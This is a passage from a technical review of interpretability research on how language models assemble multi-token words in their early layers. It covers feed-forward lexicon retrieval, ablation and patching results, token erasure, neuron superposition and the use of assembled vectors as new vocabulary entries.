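The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top one matched the token that followed in the key's best example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10 and matched up to 3.5% of the time in higher layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may not use the same coding as the output. Another possibility is that early values describe the *current* word, which a test for the next token would miss.

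Kaplan and colleagues proposed something close to this second possibility. In their account, the feed-forward layers store an inner lexicon, and the model uses the collected fragments to retrieve the whole word from it. They took single-token words, added a typing error to each so that the tokenizer split it, and ran them through Llama 2 7B. At every layer they compared the feed-forward output at the last position with the table of input embeddings. The output matched the correctly spelled word a few layers before the hidden state did.

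The peak match rate is lower for feed-forward outputs than for hidden states, though. This is expected because the hidden state is a running sum that can keep a word after a layer adds it, while a feed-forward output contains only what its own layer adds. If a word counts as found when it matches in any layer, the rate is 70% for feed-forward outputs and 66% for hidden states. The order in which matches appear in the two is better evidence for retrieval than this small difference.

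The introduction to the same paper gives 85% as the share of words with a matching feed-forward update, but the share in the experiment on typing errors is 70%. In the section that reports the measurements, 85% is how often the *hidden state* matches the word in a different experiment, before any ablation. So 70% is the better figure for how often an update carries the word, and it applies to misspelled words.

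### Removing the updates that match the word

An early match doesn't prove that the model needs the update, so Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens without it. They took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the ending, as in "eat" plus "ing". For each word, they zeroed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word at the ending's position. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two per word in a 32-layer model. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward outputs had little or no effect.

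Some of this drop was almost inevitable, because the experimenters selected the vectors that pointed most clearly to "eating", subtracted them from a sum, and measured whether the sum still pointed to "eating". But the experiment shows that no other component fully replaces the missing contribution, which was not guaranteed.

A second experiment avoids the problem by measuring what the model does with the word. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. Accuracy was 95% with the name intact and 88% with it split in two. When the name was split, removing random feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

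| Country name | Feed-forward outputs removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 95% |
| Two tokens | None | 88% |
| Two tokens | Random | 74% |
| Two tokens | Those matching the name | 41% |

The random removals lower performance by 14 points, probably because they disrupt the recall of facts, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. Removing the matching outputs lowers it by another 33. Some of those 33 points may come from lost facts too, since an output that matches "France" might carry information about France as well as its name. Random layers are also an imperfect control, because many lie at depths where the model no longer works on the word. Even so, an update that resembles the name clearly contributes more to the answer than an average one.

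### What Layer 1 contributes

Busigin and Pinter tested the feed-forward layers on the pairs of splits that share their first token, such as "fo" plus "lder" (a success) and "fo" plus "od" (a failure). On these pairs, the Layer 1 attention patch closes 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output of the same layer closes 53%. Patching in a feed-forward output from an unrelated word closes 12%. The feed-forward patch also makes the model's top next-token prediction match its prediction after the intact source word in 26.8% of runs, up from 1.9%. After the successful split, the predictions match in 64.0% of runs.

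The attention patch has little effect because the two runs already have nearly the same attention output. The outputs could have differed, since the second token determines the query and therefore how much weight each position gets. Busigin and Pinter measured an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within pairs, against 0.74 for words with different first tokens. For head 27, the most important of the three heads that carry the signal, the similarity within pairs is 0.998. When they instead put the failed run's attention output into the successful run, similarity to the intact word fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

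They conclude that attention delivers the first token and the feed-forward layer composes it with the second. The claim about attention is well supported, but the claim about composition is harder to establish from these pairs, because the feed-forward output at "lder" contains information about "lder" itself as well as about the combination "folder". Copying it into the run on "food" transfers both. A stricter control would copy the output for "lder" after a different first token, as in "bou" plus "lder". If copying that output closed much less of the gap, the difference would measure composition.

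Ablation raises a similar difficulty. Zeroing the Layer 1 feed-forward output at the last position lowers the average canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest such effect in the model. But zeroing the Layer 0 feed-forward output does comparable damage, even though patching showed that Layer 0 has not yet brought in useful information about the first token. Some of the loss at Layer 1 may therefore come from disrupting general processing of the last fragment.

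With the most important feed-forward output removed, the average word still has a canonicity of 0.78, which is between the means for the bottom and top fifths of the full pool of words. The bottom fifth has a mean of 0.65, and the model's next-token predictions for these words match those for the intact word 24% of the time. The top fifth has a mean of 0.97, and the predictions match 78% of the time. Other layers must therefore contribute a good deal.

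The two papers seem to disagree about which feed-forward layers are crucial. Kaplan and colleagues find that feed-forward layers begin to retrieve words around layers 3–4, and that removing one or two updates ruins recovery. Busigin and Pinter find that zeroing any single feed-forward output beyond Layer 3 leaves canonicity above 0.93. Averaging could explain part of the difference, because Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word, while Busigin and Pinter zeroed the same layer for all words. Suppose that each of ten layers is crucial for a different tenth of the words, and that zeroing it lowers the canonicity of those words by 0.17. Zeroing any one of the ten would then lower the average only from 0.95 to about 0.93.

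Canonicity also uses a hidden state near the end of the model as its reference, instead of an input embedding. Later layers might repair some of the damage by then, or the model might still represent the word in a form that no longer resembles its input embedding. Running both kinds of ablation on the same words would show how much each explanation accounts for.

### Whether a smooth response rules out lookup

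Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Scaling it at the first token changes almost nothing. At the last token, canonicity rises steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal setting, then declines. Because they found no threshold, they argue that the layer does not retrieve a discrete entry for each word.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment, because even a perfect dictionary would produce a smooth curve here. Let r be everything in the residual stream apart from the feed-forward output, and let u be a vector that the layer has copied whole from a table of words. Scaling gives r + αu, and the correct result is r + u. If r and u are at right angles, and u is 0.8 times as long as r, the cosine similarity between the two is

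cos(r + αu, r + u) = (1 + 0.64α) / (√(1 + 0.64α²) √1.64)

This equals 0.78 at α = 0, 0.96 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1, then falls to 0.94 at α = 2 and 0.83 at α = 4. The curve has the same general shape as the measured one, even though u came from a lookup. Scaling changes how much of the output the model receives after the layer has computed it, so it cannot show how the layer computed it.

The measurement takes place 29 layers later, and those layers are nonlinear, so a threshold could have appeared. None did, which suggests that later layers can use a weakened signal even below some minimum strength. For monitors, this means a partly assembled word may leave a partial trace in later activations.

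Experimenters could test lookup directly by blending the attention outputs from "po" and "err" in different proportions and recording whether the feed-forward output changes gradually or switches from one word to the other. But a gradual change would not refute the key-value view, because in the formula of Geva and colleagues each neuron adds more of its value as the match improves. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe neurons in newer models the same way. Each neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, which can take any size.

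The earlier papers did not propose a dictionary with one entry per word either. Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of their examples, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron. Kaplan and colleagues call their inner lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Continuous composition is compatible with both descriptions.

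Researchers still disagree about how much of the result is specific to the word. At one extreme, the weights hold content that the model learned for "folder" in particular; at the other, the layer applies general rules for joining fragments, which work for "folder" because its fragments are easy to join. The ablations cannot distinguish these explanations, because removing the output destroys the result in both cases. A more informative test would use fragments that form a plausible word absent from the training data, which general rules should be able to assemble but a stored lexicon should not.

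### From word neurons to combinations of neurons

An ordinary lexicon might have one neuron for each word, with a key that matches the word's fragments and a value that represents the word. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described neurons in early layers that looked a little like such entries because they respond to the last token of a split word. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported a more complicated arrangement.

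"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" trained probes that could use at most k neurons from a layer. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron tracks the property. The paper tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included compound expressions such as "social security", which pose the same problem as split words except that the pieces are themselves words. Many neurons in early layers each responded to a large number of unrelated short phrases, and a combination of several such neurons represented "social security".

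Suppose that three neurons each respond to a hundred phrases, and that "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three. The three neurons together identify the phrase, although none of them does so alone. A layer with 4,096 neurons contains more than 11 billion different sets of three, so in principle it could represent far more phrases than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Its drawback is that phrases that share neurons interfere with one another.

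In small test models, superposition goes together with large input weights and negative constants. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from such weight statistics that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers, where most detokenization takes place, uses much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to track a single broader property, such as whether the text is Python code. They cautioned that no available method could prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

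Findings like these led many researchers to stop studying neurons directly and study the features of sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The case for using them instead of neurons has since weakened. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that feed-forward layers are nearly as easy to interpret as the autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features.

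The broadest challenge came from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, because a negative activation adds the neuron's vector in reverse. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

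In one of its examples, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came, during training, to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron links a fragment, an abbreviation and its meaning, much as an entry in a lexicon would. In a list of texts that activate the neuron, these might look like unrelated triggers. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix meanings developed this way, by extending from one trigger to related ones. If so, some of the "unrelated" phrases found in 2023 may have had connections that nobody noticed.

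The 90% figure is an average over all of Qwen3-32B, and the layers that assemble words could differ from it. The first four of the model's 64 layers contain about 6% of its neurons, so the average could still be 90% even if every neuron in those four layers responded to a jumble of phrases. Pythia and Qwen are also different models, and the older study used different methods, so both sets of findings could be right.

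*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron missed the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

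The "John" neuron nearly represents a word, but it is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model and supplies a word the model is about to write. The model assembles words it has just read in much earlier layers. Shone and Dunlap also report that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Words may work similarly, with each neuron making an understandable contribution and none supplying the whole word.

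Measurements of how many neurons a model needs per token are consistent with this account. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also state that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

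The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grows about twentyfold. These counts cover everything the model does at a token, including predicting the next one, so we cannot tell from them how many neurons are needed to compose a word. But they make it unlikely that one neuron per layer performs most of the computation.

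Superposition may occur mainly outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, and that compressing them in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the embeddings of its 32,000 tokens cannot all be at right angles to one another, and words without their own token have to share the same space. If Linsefors is right, neurons with clear functions could still write words that overlap in the residual stream, where a probe reads them.

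Kaplan and colleagues' ablations and Busigin and Pinter's feed-forward patches both act on a whole layer's output at one position, so they cannot show whether a word depends on five neurons or five hundred. A more direct test would be to switch off single neurons in the first few layers and check whether the damage is confined to one word or spreads to others that share its fragments.

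## What the assembled representation contains and what it loses

The outputs of all the neurons involved add up in a single vector at the word's last token position. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, this vector usually identifies the word, but the word's individual tokens are harder to read from it with a probe than they were a few layers earlier.

### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the vector distinguishes real words from gibberish. They took 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens from the Gutenberg corpus, a large collection of books. They made nonwords by shuffling these tokens, but kept each token in a position where it normally occurs. The "ing" of "directing", for instance, could only end a nonword. Otherwise a probe could have spotted many nonwords just from a misplaced ending.

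The nearest-neighbor probe's accuracy is close to chance in the first layers of Llama 2 7B, climbs between layers 2 and 6, peaks at 89% in layer 13 and drops slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B follow the same pattern.

The probe might succeed just by detecting which tokens often occur together. "Un" and "h" are often adjacent because of words like "unhappiness", while two shuffled tokens may never have appeared together in the training data. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, where the tokens so far also often occur together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%, so co-occurrence alone explains little of the 89%. The control cannot rule out that the model registers how familiar the *complete* sequence is. A record of common complete sequences would produce the same result,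 and would already be a simple kind of lexicon.

The probe's mistakes suggest that it has trouble with rare words and with nonwords that resemble real ones. It classified "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "nonwith" as a word. But it did better on the ARC Nonword Database, whose invented words look plausible to English speakers, than on the shuffled nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that their shuffling removed cues that would have made the task easier.

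### Recovering the word

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the vector also identifies the specific word. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five tokens. They gave Llama 2 7B each split word along with the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text. At every layer, they checked which of the 32,000 input embeddings best matched the hidden state at the last position.

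At layer 15, the best match is the original word in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of words, the original word is the best match in at least one layer. Counting a match in any layer gives each word many chances, but a random guess would be right only once in 32,000 tries, so luck adds almost nothing. The rates are only slightly lower without the preceding text, so the model isn't simply predicting the word from its context.

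Words with no token of their own need Patchscopes, in which the model has to repeat the word from the vector alone. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 let Llama 2 7B write out all the tokens in 64% of cases. It repeats 77.4% of the words from at least one layer and never repeats the other 22.6%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this last group may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, the set of words and phrases that it can represent as units. Some of them may instead be present in a form that the repetition prompt cannot bring out. (Misspelled words do worse than correctly spelled ones, and the two methods also peak at very different depths.)

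Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on the names of people, places and organizations, but with a trained prompt instead of a written one. For each layer, they trained a single extra input vector that prompts the model to write out a name when given the hidden state from the name's last token. They used the same vector for every name, so it cannot contain the answers. The best models, including Pythia 6.9B and Microsoft's Phi-2, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and their wrong answers were often close in meaning.

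Two comparisons help to interpret this figure. Phi-2 still reproduces 33% of the names from the embedding of the last token, which contains nothing about the earlier ones, because some names are a single token and others are easy to guess from their endings. So the layers between the embedding and the middle of the model account for about half of the success. Morand and colleagues also trained new vectors to reproduce random three-token sequences that ended at the end of a word, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. If a hidden state simply stored the last few tokens, Phi-2 should have reproduced random sequences about as well as names.

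How often a name occurs in the training data matters more than how many tokens it has. We would expect this if the model learns names one by one, as entries in a lexicon. A success rate measured on common words is therefore weak evidence about the rate for rare chemical names or newly coined slang.

### Why the individual tokens become hard to read

If the last position identifies the word, it might also hold a record of the earlier tokens. Feucht and colleagues expected the hidden state at "Wars" to contain some trace of "Star". They trained linear probes on about 428,000 tokens of mixed text from the Pile, a public training dataset, and tested them on short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the 5,063 prompts that Llama 2 7B completes correctly.

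Feucht and colleagues found the opposite of what they had expected. At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy falls quickly for the preceding tokens, and even for the current one. This loss, which they call token erasure, occurs at around layer 10. The drop is much smaller at the first and middle tokens of the same subjects. When the subject is a single token, so there is nothing to merge, the probes identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time.

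The effect also appears at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, at the ends of named entities in the same articles, and in Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues argue that too few names in the probes' training data can't explain it, because the probes should then also have failed on the first and middle tokens.

### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to search for the model's implicit vocabulary. If the tokens of a word become unreadable together, a sharp drop in readability could show where a word begins and ends. For the token at position t and an offset i, let

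δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P₉(t, i)

where P₁ and P₉ are the probabilities that the probes at layers 1 and 9 give to the correct token at position t + i. A positive δ means that the token has become harder to read. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i w(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sums run over every position t from p to q and over the offsets i = −2 and i = −1. The weight w is +1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. The score therefore rises when the model loses tokens inside the sequence and falls when it loses tokens before it. The first term raises the score when the final token becomes unreadable at its own position.

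For example, Llama 2 splits the last word of "officers were patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Position of the hidden state | Token to identify | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | + |
| rolling | pat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | + |
| rolling | were | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | − |
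| pat | were | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | − |
| pat | officers | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | − |

With n = 2, the divisor is 5, which gives

ψ = (0.80 + 0.75 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05) / 5 = 0.26

If the sequence were "rolling" alone, "pat" would lie outside it and its drop would count against the score:

ψ = (0.80 − 0.75 − 0.10) / 3 ≈ −0.02

The formula thus gives the whole word a higher score than its second half. Feucht and colleagues divide up a document by scoring every possible sequence, then accepting sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap with one already accepted.

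The divisor puts short words at a disadvantage because it also counts the terms for tokens outside the word. If those tokens stay exactly as readable as before, a two-token word can score at most 2/5, or 0.40, and a three-token word 4/7, or about 0.57. Only one of Llama 2's ten highest-scoring sequences from the Pile has two tokens.

The score performs poorly as a way to list a model's vocabulary. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, it recovered about 900 sequences and roughly 0.1% of the words. One reason is that the method lists only sequences that appear more than once, which excludes many rare words.

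Multi-token words and named entities make up 44.9% of the sequences recovered for Llama 2, but only 5% of those recovered for Llama 3. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 3's vocabulary has four times as many tokens, so more of its multi-token units may be phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". This can't be the whole explanation, because the list also contains "an unincorpor" and "order of the NK", which break off in the middle of a word or name. We also have no list of a model's real units to check the results against. The average drop at the ends of words and names is well supported, but a high score for a particular sequence is weak evidence that the model treats it as a unit.

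### An unreadable token may still be recoverable

The probes show only that a linear classifier can no longer read the tokens, so "erasure" need not mean that the model has discarded them. Other results show that the same model, Llama 2 7B, can write out a word's tokens from its vectors at layers 5 to 7, well into the range over which Feucht and colleagues measure erasure. The model can therefore produce tokens from a vector in which they are already becoming hard for a probe to read. It would be enough for the vector to identify "northeastern" and for the weights of later layers to supply "n, ort, he, astern".

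Research on spelling shows the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model can do. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave Llama 3 8B three examples of words written out letter by letter and asked it to spell 19,724 single tokens. It spelled 94.4% of them correctly, although it had received each one as a single number. They also trained a small neural network to identify each letter from the token's embedding. It identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell steadily for later letters, and a linear probe could not extract the letters at all.

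Earlier papers found more spelling information in models than one might expect. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) introduced a probe that spells out tokens from the embedding matrix alone, and *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) concluded that models learn quite a lot about characters. The second paper suggests this may be because some letters correlate with grammatical features or meanings, and because tokenizers split related words in different ways, which gives the model indirect clues about their letters.

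The embedding of a token does not seem to contain its full spelling, so the model must fill in the rest later. To find where this happens, Hiraoka and Inui probed the hidden state just before the model wrote each letter. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's accuracy rises sharply a little before the middle layer. In three of the four models they studied, this rise occurs at the layer that attends most to the token being spelled. Examining only the embeddings would therefore underestimate how well the model can spell.

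The experiment shows that a model can recover details from its weights that a probe cannot find in the vector that identifies the word. These probes read positions in the spelling prompt, so they do not show that the letters ever become readable at the word's own last position. The letters already written also make the next one easier to predict, since little can follow "t o k e" except "n".

Later layers can restore information that researchers have removed from earlier ones. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used linear methods to remove properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When part of speech was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points below normal.

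A mathematical result rules out the most literal meaning of erasure. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state at their last position. The proof has three main steps:

1. The hidden state is a smooth function of the model's weights, in the strict sense that mathematicians call real-analytic. For any two prompts, the weights that make their hidden states identical must therefore be either all possible weights or a set of zero volume.
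2. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that keep their hidden states apart. This leaves only the set of zero volume, which a random starting point misses with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a spread-out range of starting points into a set of zero volume, so training does not create such collisions either.

They also compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, around five billion pairs, and found that no two were identical. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

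The conclusion is correct for information in the mathematical sense, but the proof sets no minimum size for the differences. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts in the test were only 0.001 apart. A difference that small still satisfies the theorem, even if no later layer responds to it. The recovery method that Nikolaou and colleagues built from the proof also needs more than the last position. It works from left to right, testing candidate tokens against the hidden state at each position until one matches. On GPT-2, it exactly recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from one vector for every position. The theorem shows that the last vector alone determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work.

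The early layers probably convert the tokens into a form that general linear probes cannot read. These probes were trained on all kinds of positions, and a probe trained only on the last tokens of words might find the same information in a different direction. Training such a probe would test whether the information is lost or only changes form.

The model also has less need to store a word's earlier tokens at its last position, because attention can still read them at their own positions. When Morand and colleagues gave Phi-2 the original text along with the hidden state, it reproduced 93% of names, up from 64% without the text. It reproduced only 19% of random three-token sequences, although it only had to copy the marked token and the two before it. Phi-2 is apparently much better at finding where a name starts than at counting back two tokens. A monitor that reads only the last position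 can probably detect the word more easily than its exact spelling.

### Facts collect where the tokens fade

Researchers had studied the last token of a name before anyone described erasure. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that factual information about a subject such as "The Space Needle" concentrates at the last token of the name, "le". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023) described how a model gathers information about a subject at the subject's last token in the early layers.

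Erasure happens at roughly the same depth as the model gathers these facts. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may overwrite "Star" and "Wars" while it builds a representation of *Star Wars*. The similar depth is consistent with this, but doesn't prove that building the representation causes the erasure. A more direct test would be to remove the feed-forward outputs that add the facts and see whether the tokens stay readable.

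Morand and colleagues found that averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a name makes it easier for Phi-2 to reproduce the name, which makes sense if each position contributes information about its own token. Even averaging the input embeddings, before the model processes them, lets it reproduce 51% of names. But averaging loses the order of the tokens, and the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT".

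For facts, the last token's vector works better than the average. In a second experiment, Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to train a linear map from the vector for a landmark to the vector for its country, as from "Eiffel Tower" to "France". On new landmarks, the model produced the exact name of the country in 74% of cases. Averaging the vectors made the results worse, as did a linear correction that had helped the model reproduce names. The last token therefore seems to hold relatively more information than the average about what a name refers to, and relatively less about how it is written.

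The last token of a name cannot attend to the text after it, so *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the model the sentence twice and reads the name's representation at its second appearance.

### Using assembled words as new tokens

One way to test an assembled vector is to use it in place of the word's tokens. If it holds what the model needs, the word should work as a single new vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B. For each multi-token word, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could recover the word, and they left out words that Patchscopes never recovered.

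A hidden state from layer 5 does not look like an input embedding, so it needs converting. For each layer, Kaplan and colleagues found the matrix T that minimizes

Σ |T h(t) − e(t)|², subject to TᵀT = I

where the sum runs over the existing vocabulary, h(t) is the hidden state of token t at that layer and e(t) is its embedding. The condition allows T to rotate or reflect vectors but not to stretch them. A second matrix does the same for the unembedding, so that the model can also write the new word. The researchers then trained two small corrections, shared by all the new words, and kept the rest of the model frozen.

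A simpler method, used for comparison, averages the embeddings of the word's tokens and then applies the same training. The table shows how often the model's top prediction is correct. For added words, "either form" also counts the first token of the old split as correct.

| Text | Predictions counted | Original model | Averaged embeddings | Assembled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | All tokens | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
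| English Wikipedia | Added words, either form | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| English Wikipedia | Added words, new token only | – | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Medical abstracts | All tokens | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Medical abstracts | Added words, either form | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Medical abstracts | Added words, new token only | – | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | All tokens | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |
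| Arabic Wikipedia | Added words, either form | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | Added words, new token only | – | 11.7% | 40.2% |

Replacing the original tokens with the assembled vectors lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Because the model can no longer attend to the original tokens, this is good evidence that the vectors hold most of what it needs. Averaging the separate embeddings does clearly worse, so assembly must add something they lack.

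The model has more trouble writing the new words than reading them. In the English texts, it often starts an added word with the old first token, and it predicts added words less accurately than before. In Arabic it nearly always uses the new token, but the Arabic test covers a narrow selection of words. Kaplan and colleagues tried only words that occurred at least 50 times in the test set, and Patchscopes recovered just 16% of them, compared with 73% for English Wikipedia and 58% for the medical abstracts. They suggest that many Arabic words are missing from the model's inner lexicon. The expanded vocabularies shortened the texts by 10.5% to 14.5%.

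Languages written in non-Latin scripts have the most to gain from encoding text in fewer tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 4.5 times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, and almost ten times as many for Odia. The paper tests the method of Kaplan and colleagues on topic classification and reading comprehension in 14 languages.

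Assembled vectors gave the best results for most languages in non-Latin scripts, several by around 20 points, but averaging was best for languages in the Latin script. Assembled vectors also did poorly in languages the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Māori, probably because the model assembles their words less well.

The success of averaging seems to conflict with the English results from Llama 2. This may be because Mehta and colleagues trained each new embedding separately, which could repair a poor starting point, while Kaplan and colleagues trained only corrections shared by all the words. The models and tasks also differed. Fragments in the Latin script may be more informative, since tokenizers can cut text in poorly covered scripts into single bytes that represent only part of a character.

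Mehta and colleagues also found that the model assembles parts of words before it assembles the whole word, which they call subword detokenization. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes recovers "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and the whole name at the last token in the fifth. Recovering a string therefore does not prove that the model treats it as a complete word, because the inner lexicon, at least as Patchscopes measures it, includes these intermediate fragments.

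These fragments are useful as vocabulary entries because the same one can occur in many words. FragMend, which Mehta and colleagues built on them, adds two to three times as many entries as using whole words alone. In Hindi, Gujarati and Serbian, it shortened texts more than whole words did, without performing worse. Performance fell in Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho.

A fragment's vector, however, depends on the word that contains it. The letters "the" produce one hidden state in "they" and another in "either", so the researchers had to choose between them or average them. For Odia, averaging gave 58.9% on reading comprehension, while taking the vector from the word in which recovery succeeded at the earliest layer gave 62.5%. Preferring vectors from complete words, such as "cat" on its own over the "cat" in "caterpillar", raised this to 63.0%.

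## What the later layers do with assembled words

Kaplan and colleagues could recover most words from their last token after three to five layers, although some took as many as 15. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so most of its computation happens after it has put a typical word together. The vector at the word's last position keeps changing through the later layers, so what a monitor finds there depends on which layer it reads.

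### When assembly ends

For Llama 2 7B, four methods give four different depths.

| Method | Words tested | What counts as success | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Single-token words split in two, without context | The last position holds what the remaining layers need | Layers 1–2 |
| Patchscopes | Words of several tokens, in context | The model writes out the word after receiving the vector as an input | Layers 5–7 |
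| Word/nonword probe | Words of several tokens, and shuffled tokens | The vector lies closest to those of other real words | Layer 13 |
| Logit lens | Single-token words split into two to five pieces, in context | The vector matches the word's own input embedding best | Layer 15 |

For patching, the last column gives the layers where the information arrives. For the other three methods, it gives the layers where they work best. The peak of the word/nonword probe means little, because its accuracy is almost level across the middle layers. The methods begin to succeed at much more similar depths. The probe's accuracy starts to climb at layer 2, the Patchscopes rate at layer 3 or 4, and the logit lens rate after layer 4.

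The remaining differences arise because each method requires something different from the vector. After a patch in Layer 1, 29 more layers run before Busigin and Pinter measure the result, so the patch can succeed as soon as the last position holds the information those layers need to assemble the word. Patchscopes also allows further processing, but the vector has to work as an input. The logit lens skips the later layers, so the vector itself must already match the right word.

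Kaplan and colleagues had to rotate hidden states before using them as input embeddings, so a word could be fully assembled at layer 5 and still fail the logit lens test. Applying the same rotation before the comparison would show how much of the gap between layers 5 and 15 comes from assembly and how much comes from a change of coordinates.

After layer 15, the logit lens recovers the word less and less often. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model is starting to represent the next token instead. Context from the rest of the sentence also accumulates at the word's last token. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe for successful splits on isolated words. At layer 2, it also worked on new words in Wikipedia sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. In deeper layers it did much worse than a probe trained on words in sentences, and they attribute this gap to the added context.

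### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues first proposed in 2024 that language models process text in four stages:

1. In detokenization, the early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names.
2. In feature engineering, the next layers build up features of meaning that depend on the context.
3. In prediction ensembling, many neurons together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
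4. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress features that are no longer useful and settle the final probabilities.

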